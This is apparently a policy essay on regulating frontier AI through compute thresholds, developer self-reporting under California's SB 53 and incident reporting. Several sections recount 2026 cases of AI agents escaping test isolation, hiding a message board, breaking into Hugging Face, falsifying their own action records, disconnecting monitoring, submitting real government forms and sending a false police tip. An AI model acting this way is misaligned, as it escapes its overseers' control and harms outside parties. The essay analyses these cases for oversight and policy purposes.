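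The same finding is a problem for training compute thresholds, because a developer or customer could gain capability without using more training compute. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), considers this problem for an international agreement that MIRI has proposed to halt work on superintelligence. The agreement would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for runs above 10²², with a separate limit of 10²³ on post-training. These limits are far below the thresholds in law because the agreement aims to stop development and does not have to exempt ordinary commercial models. It could still fail if people found ways to make a small model much more capable when it is used.

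A government might respond by counting inference compute as well, but a single task uses far less compute than training does. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so Llama 3.1 405B would use about 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to write ten million tokens for one task. Training it took more than four million times as much. If the law added up all inference, the total would mostly measure how popular a model was, and one long attempt to break into a power grid would be hard to pick out from millions of ordinary requests. If the law instead set a limit for each task, customers could avoid it by splitting a task into parts or running the model on their own machines. A regulator could learn a great deal from a developer's report on how its model's abilities grow with inference compute, but that report is the result of a capability test, and interpreting it takes expertise.

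## What can a government learn from reports that developers write about themselves?

Officials can use a compute threshold to decide which developers to watch, but it gives them very little information about what those developers are doing. A government that wants to know more but has few experts can require developers to describe their risks and precautions in writing. California has done this since January 2026 under SB 53, the first American law of its kind. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI legislation, reproduces the law's text.

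The law covers only catastrophic risks, meaning those in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The model must also contribute to the incident by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user. A developer can leave any other danger out of its reports, however large.

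### What California makes developers write

A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework explaining how it approaches ten matters, including how it recognises a dangerous capability, what precautions it then takes, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it handles the risks of using its own models internally. The company chooses the thresholds and precautions, and must then follow the framework. If it changes the framework materially, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. A company can therefore lawfully weaken a commitment if it discloses the change, and the public version may be out of date for up to 30 days.

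A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Smaller frontier developers need only give basic facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and a way to contact the company. Large ones must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and what else they did to follow the framework. Many developers already publish technical reports on new models, called system cards, and these satisfy the requirement if they contain the required items.

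A company does not have to publish a transparency report for models it keeps for itself. Instead, a large developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it tells the Office about. The Office must restrict access to these summaries, which are exempt from the state's public records law. The public documents therefore cover the models on sale, and only the Office receives those about the company's most advanced work.

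Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The Act does not expressly give the Office the power to demand the unredacted text.

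Only the attorney general can sue for the civil penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. For a company with annual revenue just above $500 million, that is about 0.2 per cent of revenue. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so a smaller one that never publishes a transparency report faces no fine under it.

### Checking a developer against its own words

Supporters of self-reporting think it divides the work sensibly between companies and public bodies. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement SB 53, Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues explain that companies hold much of the relevant expertise. The law therefore relies on companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, and on public bodies to verify their claims. The disclosures should also help lawmakers write better rules later. In *Regulating the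 Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that governments should begin with compulsory transparency because detailed technical rules cannot keep up with AI. A company can revise its framework in weeks, but a legislature may need a year to amend a technical standard.

Much of the checking takes no technical knowledge. Any official can see whether a framework covers the ten topics and whether a report came out on time. If a developer promises in its framework that a committee will review each model before release, a lawyer can check the minutes to see whether it did.

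But frameworks also contain conditional promises that if a model can do X, the company will do Y. Checking whether the company broke such a promise requires knowing whether the model can do X. Under SB 53, the state doesn't have to decide how much danger is acceptable, but it still has to find out what a model can do. An early dispute under the law was about a conditional promise.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

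OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, in February 2026. The company's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, sorts dangerous capabilities into levels and attaches safeguards to each. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI treated the model as its first to reach the "High" level in cybersecurity. The company was not certain that the model had reached that level but could not rule it out.

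A watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had skipped some of the safeguards its framework required. These safeguards were meant to guard against a model that deceives its developer, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The group argued that California's SB 53 had made the framework binding and that OpenAI had therefore broken state law (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, Fortune).

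OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It read the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only for models that combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for extended periods), and it said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that autonomy. The company had added a note to the system card conceding that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that readers might think any High model used internally needed the safeguards. It promised to clarify the wording in future versions. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

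A court could decide what the framework meant without knowing any machine learning, since courts routinely interpret documents. Good faith might not help OpenAI much, because the exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith applies only to the ban on false statements, and failing to comply with one's own framework is a separate violation.

Whether the model had long-range autonomy is much harder to settle. OpenAI relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement, and acknowledged in the card that it had neither robust tests for this ability nor a proper threshold. Some results in the card suggest that the model did have it. In simulated network attacks, the model kept making coherent progress through many-step operations, which OpenAI took as a sign of "improved long-horizon autonomy". Testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, saw it reach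 new findings after tens of hours of analysis. The Midas Project added that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. An official could read all of this and still not know whether the condition was met, because OpenAI had never said how much autonomy would be enough.

OpenAI wrote that it monitored internal use of the model only after the fact, and that this would not be adequate for the formal safeguards report on internal deployment. If the Midas Project reads the framework correctly, these statements considerably strengthen its case.

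The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. Prosecutors normally decline to confirm or deny investigations, but this leaves other developers unsure which reading of an unclear promise the state would enforce.

The complaint does show that published promises can help outsiders check a developer's conduct. Within days of the release, a small group with no access to the model or to OpenAI's offices had compared two public documents and found a possible violation. But much of the group's material came from details that the law probably did not require. SB 53 requires summaries, while OpenAI's card was many pages long and included unflattering results. For example, hired testers found six complete "universal jailbreaks", methods that consistently got prohibited answers past one of the model's safeguards.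 A developer could have complied with the law by publishing a short, bland summary, which would have given its critics far less information.

### A reason to promise less

Suppose one developer promises to stop training any model that solves 60 per cent of the tasks in a named hacking test, while another promises "appropriate safeguards" for models that become "significantly more capable". An official with access to the test results could quickly tell whether the first company had broken its promise, but would struggle to show that the second had. If a government enforces only what companies have written, companies have good reason to write vague promises.

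OpenAI's response to the Midas Project is consistent with this worry. The company said it would rewrite the disputed passage to make clear that the safeguards apply in fewer cases, which it says is what the passage meant all along. One episode cannot show which motive mattered, and a clearer promise has some value to a regulator even if it is narrower.

A detailed promise can still be hard to check. In July 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, several safety experts said the models appeared to have reached "Critical", the highest level in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI has said it will "halt further development" at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards. Under the definition set out in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has ...* (Nolan, 2026), a model is Critical if it can either independently find and exploit unknown flaws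 in many well-defended systems, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, thought a plain reading of the framework covered the break-in, but he saw how OpenAI could dispute that. The framework refers to exploits "of all severity levels", and the models might not have used the most severe kind, which gives an attacker deep control of a computer's operating system. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about whether the models met the standard. An official trying to enforce the promise would first have had to grade the severity of software flaws.

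OpenAI's framework is only partly voluntary in California, though Nolan's July article describes it as a voluntary commitment. OpenAI chose what to put in it, but SB 53 requires the company to have a framework and follow it.

Companies' safety frameworks were already vague before the law existed. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray, Campos and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. Most companies gave no figure for the risk they would tolerate and named no capability at which they would pause development. A company that copied the best existing practice on each criterion would have scored 52 per cent, so much improvement was possible without new science.

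The study came out before SB 53 took effect, so it can't show whether the law has made frameworks better or worse. Finding out would require comparing versions from before and after January 2026, and the duty to publish and explain changes will make that easier. A state could also set a minimum level of detail. Singer and colleagues list how detailed frameworks should be among the choices California must make in implementing the law. But an official who rejects a threshold as too vague needs some idea of what a good one would look like, and SB 53 was supposed to make that kind of knowledge unnecessary.

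### New York, Illinois and the European Union

Two other states have followed California, but their laws were not yet in force in December 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The final version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026, requires large frontier developers to "implement, publish, and adhere to" frameworks, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026). The New York State Senate's text of the act repeats parts of California's statement of purpose almost word for word.

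New York made its law much more like California's before finishing it. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one. But the state kept an important addition, which lets a new office in the Department of Financial Services (the regulator of banks and insurers) write rules under the Act, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* adds that these rules may include further reporting or publication requirements, and that developers will pay a share of the cost. If the first frameworks are too vague to enforce, New York may be able to demand more detail without waiting for its legislature.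 California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable general power under SB 53.

Under the law Illinois enacted in July 2026, large developers will have to send the state's emergency management agency regular summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists January 2027 as the start date for a disclosure statement and the whistleblower duties, and January 2028 for the frameworks and for annual outside audits, which neither California nor New York requires. The firm considers the three laws similar enough to amount to a national standard in practice. A company can use largely the same framework in every state, which should keep costs down, but any weakness in the common model will appear in all three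 laws.

The European Union takes a different approach to who reads developers' reports. Its AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025, and a Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Signing the Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must show in another way that it meets its legal duties.

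Under the Code, the developer of a model with systemic risk gives its framework and a separate report on each such model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these rules. In the model report, the developer has to justify its decision to go ahead. It describes the model and its behaviour, explains how it analysed and reduced each systemic risk, attaches any reports from outside evaluators, and argues that the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also say what foreseeable conditions would make that argument fail. The public gets only a summary, and only where publication is needed to assess or reduce the risks.

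A developer can tell the AI Office things it would never publish, such as how someone got past its safeguards. But watchdog groups can't compare the full report with the company's other statements, so checking it depends heavily on the Office's staff. California's public documents are less detailed, but many outsiders read them without pay.

Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by demanding documents, evaluating a model itself, restricting it or withdrawing it from the market. It can also impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with turnover of €10 billion, the limit would be €300 million. In California, fines would reach a similar sum only after hundreds of separate violations.

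### What companies still keep back

The best-known measure of how much developers disclose is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities began in 2023. They score each company on 100 yes-or-no indicators, with one point for each it satisfies. The indicators cover what goes into a model (such as data, labour and computing power), the model's properties, and how people use it and with what effects.

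The average transparency score rose from 37 among ten companies in 2023 to 58 among fourteen in 2024, then fell to 40 among thirteen in the third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Wan, Klyman, Kapoor and colleagues. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their training compute, and how people used their products after release. The large frontier developers scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these developers want to avoid the embarrassment of a very low score but have little reason to lead.

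The 18-point fall probably overstates how much less open developers have become. The 2025 edition introduced new indicators and scored several companies for the first time, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, so the two averages measure somewhat different things. The fall still counts against the view that public pressure alone will make developers more open, and it supports the California legislature's finding that voluntary reporting had been inconsistent and insufficient.

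SB 53 would do little to raise these scores. It doesn't require developers to disclose training data or training compute, and the items that every frontier developer must report, such as supported languages, are among the least sensitive facts about a model. European law does require developers to publish a summary of the data they trained a model on. The scores also don't measure safety, so a company could score very well by honestly describing a dangerous model in great detail.

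### Who reads them?

Research on compulsory disclosure in other fields is discouraging. Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, two American law professors, reviewed it in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), with examples such as mortgage papers, medical consent forms and online terms of service. They argue that a mandate works only if lawmakers choose the right information, companies present it properly, and recipients read it, understand it and use it to make a better decision. At least one of these steps usually fails. Most people don't read the documents, and many who try can't follow them. Ben-Shahar and Schneider think lawmakers keep passing such mandates because disclosure costs the government little and offends hardly anyone.

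This may also help explain why SB 53 became law but Governor Newsom vetoed its predecessor. The earlier bill would have required safety tests for some models before release, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

System cards are hard to read. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.3-Codex reports that the UK AI Security Institute spent about ten hours developing a jailbreak that "achieved 0.778 pass@200", meaning that it succeeded on roughly 78 per cent of the harmful test requests if the attacker could try each one up to 200 times. A specialist would want to know how hard the requests were and whether OpenAI's monitoring would have stopped someone making 200 attempts. An official without that background might not know whether 78 per cent was alarming or normal.

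A common argument for these reports is that rival developers, journalists, investors and academic researchers can read them on the state's behalf, so ordinary citizens don't have to. Some of these readers understand the subject better than any ministry does. The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint worked this way. An advocacy group noticed the problem, a lawyer at another group examined the wording, and a reporter put their questions to OpenAI and the attorney general's office. The state didn't have to act until someone brought it a specific allegation.

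I would not want to lean on that reply too heavily.

Outside readers choose which reports to read, and a famous company's flagship model will attract more of them than a little-known developer's third update. Rival companies have the most expertise, but one with a loosely worded framework may not want to invite a close reading of another's. None of these readers can see the confidential summaries of internal use or force a developer to answer questions, as Nolan found when OpenAI declined to say whether its models were Critical.

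Disclosure seems to work better when readers get something simple that they can act on. For years, a leading example of successful disclosure was Los Angeles, which began making restaurants display hygiene grades in 1998. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by about 20 per cent. Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader (2019) re-examined the case with better data, including a large salmonella outbreak that had begun before the grades, and found that the result did not hold up. Even if it had, trained public inspectors visited each kitchen to decide the grades, whereas developers write their own reports under SB 53.

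### Employees and subpoenas

An outsider can spot contradictions between published documents, but someone usually has to know what happened inside the company to discover that a clear and consistent document is false. SB 53 therefore protects some employees who report problems. This suits a government with little expertise, because these employees already understand the model and can tell officials which claims to doubt and which records to request.

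The protection covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not use a contract to stop them from reporting, or retaliate against them for it, if they have reasonable cause to believe that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk or that it has broken the law's transparency rules. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with power to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports every quarter with directors and officers, except any accused of wrongdoing in them. If an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same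 way without the report.

Critics think California's AI law protects too few whistleblowers. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. An engineer who trains models but has no safety duties might see that someone had switched off a monitoring system and still not qualify for protection.

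California's general whistleblower law partly fills this gap. It already protects employees who report violations of law to the government, and SB 53 expressly preserves that right for employees outside the covered group. Because SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to ignore its own framework, the engineer could report a broken safety promise as a breach of state law. The engineer would have weaker protection if the danger were serious but no law or framework forbade it. A vague framework therefore also leaves potential whistleblowers with fewer violations to report.

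SB 53's list of protected recipients also leaves out journalists, though they have been an important source for regulators. In an August letter to OpenAI about the Hugging Face break-in, state attorneys general (2026) quoted press accounts that relied on people familiar with the company. According to one account, there were cases in earlier tests where "monitoring systems had been disconnected". According to another, evaluations generated data so quickly that employees sometimes struggled to keep up. A summary of internal risks ought to contain facts like these.

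Illinois will require confidential reporting channels for employees from 2027 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). That year, California's attorney general must also publish a first anonymised report on disclosures from covered employees, which should give some idea of whether people use the protection.

California has also used older laws. In November 2026 the state sued OpenAI, and the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The reasoning resembles SB 53's, since the attorney general alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its own internal policies. The court has not yet tested these claims.

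The complaint also describes how hard it was to get information. By the state's account, OpenAI answered subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, but it told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. A subpoena is far stronger than a duty to submit a summary, yet even with subpoenas the state was still arguing with the company over what had happened in the other cases.

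## Does incident reporting bring unforeseen dangers to light?

Incident reporting starts from what has gone wrong, so it can reveal dangers that nobody foresaw. Subpoenas, by contrast, work best when officials already know what to ask for, and in a safety framework a developer can describe only the risks that somebody has thought of.

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the US State Department (Hoefer 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form, but when the copy failed to load, it found the real form on the department's website and submitted that. The department processed none of the applications. Few legislators would have listed this among the dangers of AI, but anyone can see that it should not have happened. Hoefer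 argues that as such reports accumulate, they can show which controls fail repeatedly, which safeguards catch the failures, and which alarming events rarely lead to harm.

A government that relies on incident reports doesn't have to predict how models will fail, but it depends on a chain of people, some of whom need a great deal of expertise.

| Step | Who acts | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|
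| Detection | The developer | How to spot misbehaviour among thousands of running agents |
| Definition | The legislature | Which events deserve a report |
| Deadline | The developer and a clerk | The date of discovery |
| Triage | The agency | Whether a report describes something routine or something new |
| Follow-up | Investigators | Why the model did it, and whether the developer's remedy will work |
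| Publication | The agency | What other developers can learn from, and what would help attackers |

### Four kinds of critical safety incident

SB 53 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents. The statute, as AGORA reproduces it, recognises four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
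- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Deception during a test meant to provoke it does not count.

A catastrophic risk is a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion of damage, so the second kind of incident requires harm on that scale. Only the fourth kind requires neither injury nor damage.

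A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the California Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The shorter deadline doesn't widen the range of events that must be reported, because it applies only to those that already count as critical safety incidents.

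The report can be very brief. It must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the event involved internal use of a model. The developer may send more information later but doesn't have to.

Developers and members of the public can submit reports to Cal OES through an online portal run by its cybersecurity centre, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The Office must review developers' reports and may review those from the public. It can pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. CalMatters (2025) pointed out that nobody else can get them through a records request, and that even legislators may receive versions with trade secrets removed.

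There is no published count of the reports California received in the law's first year. Cal OES must produce its first anonymised summary from January 2027. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* rates countries' arrangements on whether they include a reporting channel, a legal duty to report, coverage of near misses, ways to share information, and official records of how authorities handled actual cases (*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026)). By these criteria, California has the channel, the duty and some information sharing, but it largely leaves out near misses and has not yet published a record of how it handled cases.

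### The break-in at Hugging Face

The law's first major test came in July 2026. OpenAI was running an evaluation called ExploitGym, in which agents (copies of a model that work through a task on their own) attack a piece of software to retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI used weaker safeguards than in its public products to find out what the models could do. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet. But they all downloaded software from the same internal store, and found ways to leave messages there and reach the internet through it.

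The first message dates from 12 May, during training, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and also found cases of forbidden internet access. But the managers who handled a security incident on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand how much the agents were communicating. Their staff rebuilt the store, which happened to erase the board, and testing resumed. By 8 July the agents had made a new one.

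Over the next few days, agents found login details online, discovered previously unknown flaws, and used both to break into Hugging Face. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data. Hugging Face disclosed an attack on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring triggered an alert on 19 July, after agents had turned back to the company's own network, and its staff linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI also told the European Union's AI Office.

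OpenAI then invited in a small team led by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored, and less to steal the answers. Many had tasks with no solution. OpenAI reported that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on the board.

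A state official listing AI dangers in 2025 would probably not have included a message board for agents with impossible tasks. Incident reporting is meant to bring this kind of event to a government's attention.

### Why California's law missed it

State officials said the break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Sources give different explanations for this, and the statute supports some better than others.

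The most common explanation is that nobody suffered the kind of harm that triggers the law's reporting duty. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, describes the duty as applying when unauthorised access or loss of control leads to injuries or damage. That is roughly right for the first three kinds of incident, although property damage counts only above $1 billion. Legislators intended this limit, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill shortly before it passed, says that some incident categories were narrowed for opponents to events that "actually result in harm".

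But an incident can be of the fourth kind even if it does no harm, and the break-in came fairly close to qualifying. METR found that agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. ExploitGym tests hacking, so it was arguably not "designed to elicit" deception of the developer. The remaining question is whether the deception demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. LawAI, a legal research institute, thinks no developer can make that judgement with confidence. An official at Cal OES would find it even harder.

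OpenAI's request to California suggests another explanation. According to The Next Web, the company asked the state after the break-in to extend SB 53 to frontier models still in training or evaluation. That request could give the impression that the law covers only released models, but the law's text suggests that developers must report incidents involving unreleased models too. The duty covers any incident "pertaining to" a developer's frontier models, and the form has to state whether internal use was involved, which would make little sense if only released models counted. Someone who has started training a frontier model is already a frontier developer. The law might miss a partly trained model that has not yet used 10²⁶ operations, but that limit is based on compute, not release. The confusion may come from the transparency reports, which developers must publish only for models they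 release.

The third explanation is the compute threshold, which Anthropic's Sam McCandlish favoured in December. SB 53 requires incident reports only for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and only encourages them for others. If the models involved were below that threshold, OpenAI would have had no duty to report the attack even if it had killed someone. OpenAI has said only that the main model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model that was also involved. LawAI notes that public data do not show whether the main model exceeded the threshold.

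The harm requirement is therefore the best-supported explanation, since it excludes three of the four kinds regardless of the compute figure. The fourth kind depends on a judgement about risk, which the compute threshold could make unnecessary. Governor Newsom also seems to have seen the definition as the problem. In September he asked for advice on widening it to cover "recently reported incidents" (State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026)), and in November the state's advisers recommended expanding incident reporting (Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026)).

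### Shorter deadlines and other definitions

From the start of 2027, New York and Illinois will give developers 72 hours to report incidents. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), both states use essentially the same definition of a reportable incident as California, and no AI breakout so far has clearly met it. A 72-hour deadline would have made no difference to the Hugging Face case if OpenAI had no duty to report it.

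European law requires developers of models with systemic risk to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office without undue delay. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

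LawAI explains that legislators wrote this definition for AI systems with a particular purpose and did not adapt it when they added rules for general-purpose models. "Property" here seems to mean physical objects, so the definition may not cover an attack that only copies data or takes over servers.

The European Commission has tried to fill the gap with guidelines that treat serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, treats them similarly, but neither document binds a court. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack but not an incident in May, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software library, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' login details. Anyone who reads the Code broadly would expect OpenAI to report both.

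The Act also generally applies only to models on the European market, and OpenAI never meant to release the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. LawAI thinks the duty to report probably arose because GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July, was also involved. If the attack had involved only unreleased models, the EU might not have received a report.

Unlike California, Europe received a report from OpenAI. The AI Office judged it insufficient and opened an investigation, according to Fischer and Presta. A vague definition and a company willing to read it generously were enough to start that process, but continuing it required officials who could tell that the report was incomplete.

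In October 2026, three US federal bodies, the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA, published guidance with a broader definition. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent, without instruction, takes significant actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. Hoefer emphasises that this counts even if nobody outside the company is affected. The guidance also defines a near miss as an event that stopped short of an incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The Hugging Face break-in would clearly qualify as a control incident, and the visa applications very probably would too. But the guidance is voluntary, so it helps companies that want to report without compelling others to do so.

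### The time before discovery

All these legal deadlines start only when the developer discovers an incident, which may take months.

Another of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October. The police complained of a delay of about two months, but nearly all of it came before anyone at Anthropic knew about the tip. A 72-hour reporting deadline would have shortened the delay by a few days at most.

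A similar incident happened in Australia in June, when an OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The government learned of it in September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026). The prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". Fischer and Presta write that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach before emailing a general public inbox. The company later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its own investigation.

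A strict deadline would have removed most of that last month, but not the earlier weeks in which OpenAI did not know about the breach. Australia had no such deadline to enforce. It hosts no frontier developer, and the rules in California and Europe require developers to report to the authorities there. Even if SB 53 had covered the breach, the law does not include foreign governments among the bodies to which Cal OES may pass a report. The Australian authorities depended on OpenAI to find the breach, recognise that it mattered and send the report to the right place.

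This makes detection the step where expertise matters most, and the developer does almost all of it. In OpenAI's case, one team had seen part of the problem in May, but the people in charge of security had not worked out the whole problem by July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists this among several signs the company missed or failed to act on. SB 53 requires large developers to explain in their safety frameworks how they identify critical safety incidents. But the law sets no minimum standard for monitoring, so a company that monitors less carefully will have fewer incidents to report.

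People other than developers also run AI agents. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) point to University of Toronto research in which models that anyone can download powered a worm, a program that spreads itself between devices. The company that trained a downloadable model may never see what the model does on someone else's computer. Matias and Zhang argue that such cases require independent reporting, which need not go through a developer. The public can already use California's portal, but someone who has just been hacked may not know that an AI agent was responsible, much less how many operations went into training it.

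### What companies disclose without being asked

Much of what governments know about these events comes from companies that had no clear duty to disclose them. By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that California's attorney general was demanding more information as the number of notices grew.

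These disclosures were useful because they contain far more detail than SB 53's short form would require, and because they prompted rival companies to search their own records, which no regulator had told them to do. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of the Hugging Face announcement. Matias and Zhang say that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed incidents of this sort at the other firms.

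The 19 cases are still only a selection, since California says OpenAI admitted to more than 80 losses of control in testing. The two figures probably count somewhat different things, but if they are roughly comparable, the public has learned of fewer than a quarter of the cases.

According to Fischer and Presta, Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and Google told the public nearly two months later, only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. When disclosure is voluntary, the company that reports the most incidents can look the most dangerous. A law requiring all developers to report incidents would make such comparisons fairer, provided they all looked equally hard for incidents.

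### Finding out why

Once a report arrives, someone at the agency has to decide whether it matters. Singer and colleagues list this triage among the design choices California still has to make. A report that an agent "accessed an external service without authorisation" could describe a trivial mistake or the first sign of another incident like the Hugging Face one. To tell which, the agency needs to know what the agent was supposed to be doing, how it got out, and whether earlier reports describe the same route.

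Following up on a report takes even more expertise. METR wants investigators to establish which models took part, what safeguards were active, whether the agents tried to deceive people, and which parts of training encouraged the behaviour. It also wants them to check whether the developer's planned remedy would address the cause. A full investigation could take weeks or months (The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*). SB 53 does not authorise Cal OES to require one.

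The Hugging Face investigation shows how difficult this is even for specialists. Three people spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. Their evidence included more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they handed much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove any non-public information from their report. METR stands by its conclusions and says OpenAI was very forthcoming. But it also says it knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its decisions about the text.

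One commenter on the forum LessWrong blamed OpenAI for these terms and called for access and editorial independence like those of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates air crashes (*Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*). GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from an AI governance think tank, also recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.

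### Lessons from aviation

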